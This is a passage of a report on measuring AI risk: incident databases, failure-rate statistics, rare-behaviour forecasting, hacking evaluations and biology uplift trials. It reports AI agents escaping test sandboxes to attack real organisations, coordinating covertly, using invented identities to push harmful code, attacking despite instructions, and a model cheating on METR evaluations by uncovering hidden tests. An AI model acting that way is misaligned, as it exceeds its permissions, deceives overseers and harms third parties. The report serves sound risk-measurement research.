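The MIT tracker's totals are 179 incidents for 2023, 307 for 2024 and 453 for 2025, according to the news site IT-Online's report on a study by the insurer Allianz Commercial. Stanford's totals come from the same database but are lower. The table's 2023 figure is calculated from the 56.4% rise from 2023 to 2024 reported in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025).

| Year | Stanford HAI | MIT tracker |
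|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 179 |
| 2024 | 233 | 307 |
| 2025 | 362 | 453 |

The most likely reason for the gap is that the editors are still adding old incidents. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's figures for past years keep changing. Comparing a newly published total for the latest year with an older year's total will underestimate the growth, because the editors have had more time to add incidents to the older year.

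In both series, the number of recorded incidents grew by a factor of about 2.5 in two years. That number is the product of the amount of use, the number of incidents per use, and the share of incidents that somebody reports. Assuming the share reported stayed the same, incidents per use rose by about 70% if people used AI 1.5 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, did not change if they used it 2.5 times as much, and halved if they used it five times as much. The MIT figures are compatible with all three. Changes in reporting add more possibilities, since greater interest in AI among journalists can double the total without any change in the systems.

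The rising total does show that more people are coming to public notice as victims of AI systems, which matters to the people who have to help them. The database also serves its editors' purpose of making similar incidents less likely, because engineers can learn from an accident without knowing how often such accidents happen.

### What a rate for AI would need

At the ammonia store, the definition of "catastrophic rupture" affected the distances more than any choice of software. "Incident" is harder to define. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud, and many of the children were placed in foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one for each family, and find it unclear when the harm began or ended. A chatbot with millions of users that rarely states a falsehood may still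 mislead thousands of them, and a database could record this thousands of times, once, or never. Some harms, such as the spread of misinformation through recommendation systems, may be impossible to observe in any one person. The editors' answers to such questions would change the incident rate by orders of magnitude, even if the systems and their users behaved identically.

AI incidents are also reported unevenly. People notice when a tank bursts, and offshore operators must by law report leaks, but a job applicant whom an AI system has rejected unfairly may never learn that a system was involved. Contributions to the AI Incident Database are voluntary, and Stanford HAI finds that they favour English-language media and highly visible events. The problem is worse for misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists,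 who pointed out that developers tend to publicise successes rather than failures. Incident records often establish that something happened, but not which AI tools the people involved used or how much the tools contributed. Public lists of software vulnerabilities usually omit AI's role even when other sources have confirmed it. Insurers, similarly, may record a loss that AI caused as cyber crime or product liability.

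Developers have the best chance of measuring exposure because they hold the usage logs, while outsiders see only the totals that companies choose to publish. But anyone can download some models and run them on a private computer, where nobody else keeps a log. Even with complete logs, analysts would have to choose which unit to count. For voice-cloning fraud, exposure might be the number of recordings the system makes, the number of calls the fraudsters place or the number of people who have access to the software. The rate per recording could fall while the number of victims rose.

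Finally, the population has to stay roughly the same for long enough to accumulate events, as the population of storage tanks does. The mix of AI incidents changes from year to year. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, up steeply since 2022. The share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that were not capable or robust enough shrank. An average over those years would not describe any particular system, much as a brittle fracture rate averaged over all installations does not describe any one of them.

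The first of these findings also does not show that image generators are especially dangerous, because the share of incidents that involve image generators is not the chance that an image generator causes an incident. Likewise, the share of leaks that occur at flanges is not the leak rate of a flange.

Past records contain nothing on new kinds of incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after a developer has released a system, and cause incidents of a type that nobody anticipated. Estimating how much AI adds to the frequency of network attacks also requires knowing the frequency without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to become harder to obtain as attackers work AI into their operations in ways that are not obvious. They suggest that controlled trials may then be the only way to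 measure the effect.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into the networks of real organisations while their developers were testing them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity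 tests* (2026).

These events are much better documented than most entries in an incident database, and they show that such a breach can happen. Estimating a rate from them is harder, because the attack on Hugging Face might count as one event or as 700. One is the more defensible count, since the Poisson calculation assumes independent events and the agents coordinated through a shared message board.

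The exposure should be something like the number of test runs in which a capable agent could have found a route to the internet. Only the developers could supply this number, and even they might have trouble, because misconfigured runs count as exposed and people are least likely to have noticed the configuration errors that led to no breach. If, hypothetically, there had been 10,000 such runs and one breach, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 runs, with a 95% range from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

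Such a rate would apply only to the tests as they were then. Anthropic later halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training, and OpenAI strengthened its controls. Miller makes the same observation about process plants, where engineers investigate a failure and repair its cause before restarting the equipment, so the next failure does not come from the old distribution. Such repairs make the systems safer but the earlier record less informative. The next model may also be better at finding a way out, so nobody can tell from the July record whether the rate has gone up or down.

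### Driverless cars

Incident records can supply base rates for some AI systems, such as self-driving cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the taxis' record up to the end of January 2025. It uses crash reports that the American road safety regulator requires and mileage data from Waymo. It compares the taxis' crash rates with human crash rates calculated for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

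The taxis had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with a reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury. Collisions with other vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the reduction. Waymo's rate of such collisions with a reported injury was 96% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The taxis did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types the researchers compared.

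The researchers work for Waymo, which supplied the mileage. Many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police, so the human rate for minor injuries depends on a correction for underreporting. There is also not enough mileage to compare deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, so fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles. Waymo also kept changing its software, so the combined rate covers several versions. A rate for city streets may not hold on motorways or in heavy snow.

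Even so, this is a base rate in the engineers' sense, with a count, an exposure and a range. It exists because crashes are easy to recognise, a regulator requires the reports, and a mile on a given kind of street presents much the same hazards to any driver. That similarity also makes the comparison with people possible. An AI system with a single job, such as reading X-rays, might meet similar conditions, since a hospital can count the scans and check the diagnoses. But a message to a general-purpose system may be a request for a recipe or for help with an attack on a power station, so a rate per message means very little.

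### What reporting laws will add

Governments have begun to make some reporting compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but less time if someone has died. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

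California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The office will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers stolen model weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody died, would seem to qualify only under the deception clause. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

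These duties should give analysts a more complete and better-defined count than news stories can. A narrow definition helps make the count complete, since few developers could overlook an incident that serious, but it may also produce years with no reports. None of the three laws requires incident reports to state the exposure. The AI Act comes closest, because its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk include the number of registered users, but it does not link that number to the incident reports.

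A regulator could ask for exposure data without adding much paperwork. After an agent breaks into a system, for example, the developer could report how many hours its agents had run with similar tools and network access, and how many of those hours came before the last change to the safeguards. This would follow HSE's recommended practice for offshore data, and developers could take most of the figures from their own logs. It would help less with misuse, because the relevant exposure there is the number of people who want to cause harm, which no developer can count.

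## What test runs can show about rare failures

Incident records usually lack a measure of exposure, the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Developers can measure exposure in controlled tests by counting the runs. But the worst failures are rare, so a test of practical length will probably contain none of them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

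(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, a thousand clean trials show only that the system fails less than about once in 330 trials. The formula also works for hours or vessel-years. HSE's limit of 2.5 failures per million vessel-years for LPG tanks, based on 280,000 vessel-years without a failure, corresponds to 50% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same record gives a limit of about 11 per million.

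Some safety-critical software has to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, uses a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114,000 years, and budgets rarely allow more copies than that. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

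Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line through the data implies that each fix cuts the rate about fourfold and that the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take another 340,000 years.

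The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot establish independence either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

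Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly concluded that the reliability required of critical software often cannot be demonstrated. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, while noting that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

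Engineers seldom start from complete ignorance, however. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Strigini argues that they should ask how much failure-free operation adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose they are 90% sure that a system meets the billion-hour target, and the alternative is that it fails once in a thousand hours. A year without failure raises their confidence to 99.998%. If the alternative is one failure in 10 million hours, the same year raises it only to 90.01%. Testing can quickly rule out a system that fails often, but it barely helps distinguish one that fails every 10 million hours from one that meets the target. Confidence that a system meets the target has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of the design.

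### Test-driving

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. At the American rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. Showing how much better they are takes longer, because estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 100 deaths, which at the human rate means more than 7 billion miles.

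Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing how reliably self-driving cars avoid deaths and injuries would take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of test miles, which the test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive. Paddock told the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, in *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*, that even 10 million miles would support no statistical conclusions. After 10 million miles without a death, the cars could still have a death rate 23 times that of human drivers. Waymo has since driven enough miles to compare injury rates, but it did so while carrying passengers, so the evidence came after the release it would ideally have justified.

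### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so testing is much faster than for an aircraft computer. But deployed models receive billions of queries a day. Showing that a model fails less than once in a billion queries would take 3 billion test queries, and a person or an automated grader would have to judge every answer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to assess rare failures with far fewer test runs. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own Claude models. They reasoned that a pass-or-fail record leaves out useful information because language models choose their words partly at random. A query that got a safe answer once might get a harmful answer one time in a thousand. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they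 can estimate it by asking the same question many times. For one specific harmful answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
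4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight.

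As a simplified example, suppose the line is drawn through two points instead of ten. The riskiest 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Here the exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, so the next exponents are −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19.

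| Number of queries | Forecast chance that the riskiest one elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

No test query was likely to produce the behaviour, but the forecast implies that some query in a large deployment probably will have a substantial chance of doing so. The forecast in this example also depends heavily on a few queries. If the second measurement had been 1 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60. Fitting ten points reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

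Researchers tested a method for forecasting rare failures on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces the targeted output) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

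The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. Overestimates are safer, since an underestimate would wrongly reassure a developer.

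Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful, and found that it can be high even when no single query is very risky. In another test, the model chose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under thousands of different standing instructions. The forecasts were accurate there too, though a multiple-choice answer may be weak evidence of what a model does when it acts freely.

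These results depend on the test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. The researchers drew both from one pool, but real attackers read the refusals and change their approach. The method also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries already lie on the straight part of the curve. If a rare kind of query, such as one in an unusual language, behaves quite differently and none is in the test set, the line won't account for it. The deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to the billions that a popular model receives in a day is an extrapolation by a factor of a million or more. Jones and colleagues expect it to hold, but checking would be too expensive.

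They suggest applying the method to live traffic instead, so that a developer could track the riskiest queries as they arrive and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would help the forecast reflect changes in what users ask, but the public would already be exposed to the risk while the developer was learning about it.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, unexpectedly observed a behaviour directly in test runs, without needing to extrapolate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network, carried out by agents with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used invented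 identities to press for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. By AISI's counts, one of the 10 runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The last row of the table uses the zero-failure bound.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% range |
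|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% |

The overall 8.2% is therefore not the rate for any one model, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The clean records of the other five models are weak evidence, since they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model with nine clean runs might still behave this way in more than a quarter of further runs.

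The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 unsanctioned actions it catalogued came mostly from one sustained line of activity. The same problem arose in the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents coordinated.

### From the test to deployment

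AISI had created unusual conditions. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and left the internet open so that agents could download tools. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistakes do not explain everything. But AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

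If one in 100,000 sessions outside the laboratory resembled the test, those sessions would contribute about 8 unsanctioned runs per 10 million sessions overall. The remaining sessions could contribute more in total, even at a very low rate, because there are so many of them, but the test does not measure their rate. A risk estimate needs both that rate and the share of sessions that resemble the test, and the 122 runs contain no information about either.

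A much larger set of tests shows how strongly the conditions affect the rate. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking test runs and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. That is about one in 47,000 runs, with a range from one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. AISI's rate is almost 4,000 times as high. The two organisations counted different things, since Anthropic's figure covers only unauthorised access to real systems. But most of the gap is probably because Anthropic's agents had fewer chances to reach real systems, as its test environments were supposed to be sealed and only a misconfiguration let some agents out. Neither figure is the rate for a customer's agent that has legitimate internet access and working filters.

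AISI has since deliberately tested for the behaviour in a full simulation of the internet, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests, so its zero is less certain than the other figures. The models may also have recognised that the internet was simulated. Because the simulations were similar, the models can still be compared. The rate rose more than fourfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a developer who had assumed that Sol's rate would hold for its successor would have badly underestimated the problem.

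### How close this comes to a hazard model

Like a hazard model, Jones and colleagues' method makes forecasts for cases beyond those researchers have measured, and they can check its forecasts against measurements. But it is less accurate than the dispersion models, which as a group came within about a factor of two of the measured chlorine.

The larger difference is that an analyst can put a new wind speed or leak rate into the dispersion formula, while the forecasting line has only one variable, the number of queries. If researchers strengthen the filter, open an internet connection, set a harder task or use a newer model, they must measure again and draw a new line. The line also estimates only how likely the behaviour is, so the harm that follows needs a separate estimate.

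Experiments could supply some of the missing terms. In one such experiment, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra then attacked only occasionally. A fuller experiment might use two settings each for the filters, internet access, the clarity of the instructions and the difficulty of the task, and test all 16 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take 3,000 runs without a failure, or 48,000 in all. This is feasible for a short task, and Anthropic has already reviewed about three times as many runs. The experiment would still leave out conditions that nobody thought to vary, and AISI considers finding failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent and unsolved problem.

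## What capability evaluations and uplift trials measure

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when asked, such as when a tester tells it to break into a network, whereas the runs that AISI and Anthropic counted show how often agents do things nobody asked for. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most published attempts to estimate AI risk only measure capabilities.

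For deliberate misuse, the simplest risk calculation has three terms:

harm per year = N × p × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. AI could raise all three. Uplift is the increase in p when the attacker has AI help, and researchers usually express it as a ratio.

Evidence about these terms comes from three kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or short tasks with known answers, and the score is the share the system gets right. A high score shows that the system knows something an attacker would need, but it does not give a value for p, because the attacker still has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work.

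A simulated task environment is a working copy of what an attacker would face, such as a company network built from virtual machines. The share of attempts that succeed is an estimate of p for an attack the system carries out alone, under simulated conditions.

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly give some people AI help and withhold it from others, then compare how many succeed. The difference in success rates estimates uplift for people like the participants.

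None of these tests measures N or h. The computing cost of an attack in an environment can provide weak evidence about N, since a cost of a few hundred dollars will deter few attackers.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI has a suite of 96 short hacking tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each task tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack combines dozens of steps.

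AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

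AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95% range is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two versions. Better evidence of progress comes from "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The earlier version got stuck in the office part of that network, and the newer one completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

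Both simulations begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and AISI planted the weaknesses that the model has to find. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. If each step of a 32-step attack carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and end it, the chance of getting through all the steps would be 0.95³² ≈ 19%, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. Without a penalty, the model can also easily try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about two thirds of the time, whereas on a defended network the first failure might alert the owner.

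In December AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attack (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

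The range was still easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched it or responded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in defences. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

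Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Calculating the risk requires knowing what share of real networks the models could break into. Repeated attacks on one simulated network can't establish this, because the share depends on how real networks differ.

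### Novices in a laboratory

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which requires a trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

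The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 to work with only the internet and 77 to work with the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

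The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The virus was a type laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed the middle three tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
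|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The ratio of the two success rates on the main measure is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The AI group did better on cell culture and finished about six days sooner, but the difference in success was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session.

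After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the many successes in cell culture help to estimate the effect on tasks that hardly anyone completed. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If the internet group's 6.6% is the baseline, the core-task estimate implies a success rate of about 9% with AI (range 5% to 16%).

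These estimates are more useful than the raw comparison, but they assume that the tasks were alike, and there are signs that they were not. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For DNA assembly, they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, so although the AI group ordered materials sooner, it got them right no more often.

A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but not finish. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

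The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, four times the actual group size.

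AI developers have run trials too. In 2024, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published one in which 50 biologists and 50 students wrote answers to questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. The trial could include experts and took hours instead of weeks, but its result is harder to use because a gain in points on a written answer does not convert into a change in p. The laboratory trial counted successes, so its ratio can go straight into the calculation.

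Earlier laboratory trials, including one by Anthropic, were small, short or both. A trial with ten people can show very little. If four of five people succeed with AI and one of five without it, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about one time in ten.

### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues conclude that effects larger than about 2.6 are unlikely for a typical task, but they warn against using that limit as an estimate of the worst case. The limit applies to beginners using those models over eight weeks.

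The result also became outdated quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. In AISI's hacking tests, the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months at the time, and later models exceeded that trend. AI capabilities in biology may improve at a different pace, but six months is long enough for newer models to replace those tested.

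If newer models are at least as helpful as older ones, the uplift measured in 2025 is a lower limit for the models of late 2026, though a weak one, since the range includes no effect. It is not an upper limit, because a better model might stop making errors such as the wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have already reduced such errors.

Other findings should stay useful longer. The internet group's success rates do not depend on any AI model, so they can serve as a baseline for later trials if the participants and tasks are similar. The trial also showed which tasks stop beginners. Cell culture was manageable with the internet alone, although the researchers had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder than expected. A new trial could concentrate on these two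 tasks, and would need fewer people if it gave them more time.

### How a score can mislead

A test stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it. AISI's short hacking tasks include only six that take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. This showed that the model can handle tasks of at least that length, but not where its limit lies. Tests on real software still leave room to measure improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses graded challenges that require finding unknown weaknesses in real products. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "easy" ones, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category. The labels are a poor guide to what models find difficult, though, because Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones.

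Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little time or poor tools. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each short task, so that it can compare models over the years. It allows up to 100 million for the network simulations, where recent models were still improving when they hit the limit. AISI therefore treats its results as a minimum. The laboratory trial had a similar weakness, since attackers might spend far more than four hours learning to use the models.

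Scoring can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

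| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The same set of runs can produce such different figures because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model solves two of eight long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers drop those runs, and 75% if cheating counts as success. The long tasks determine the estimated horizon, and METR lacked data on several of them because Sol cheated.

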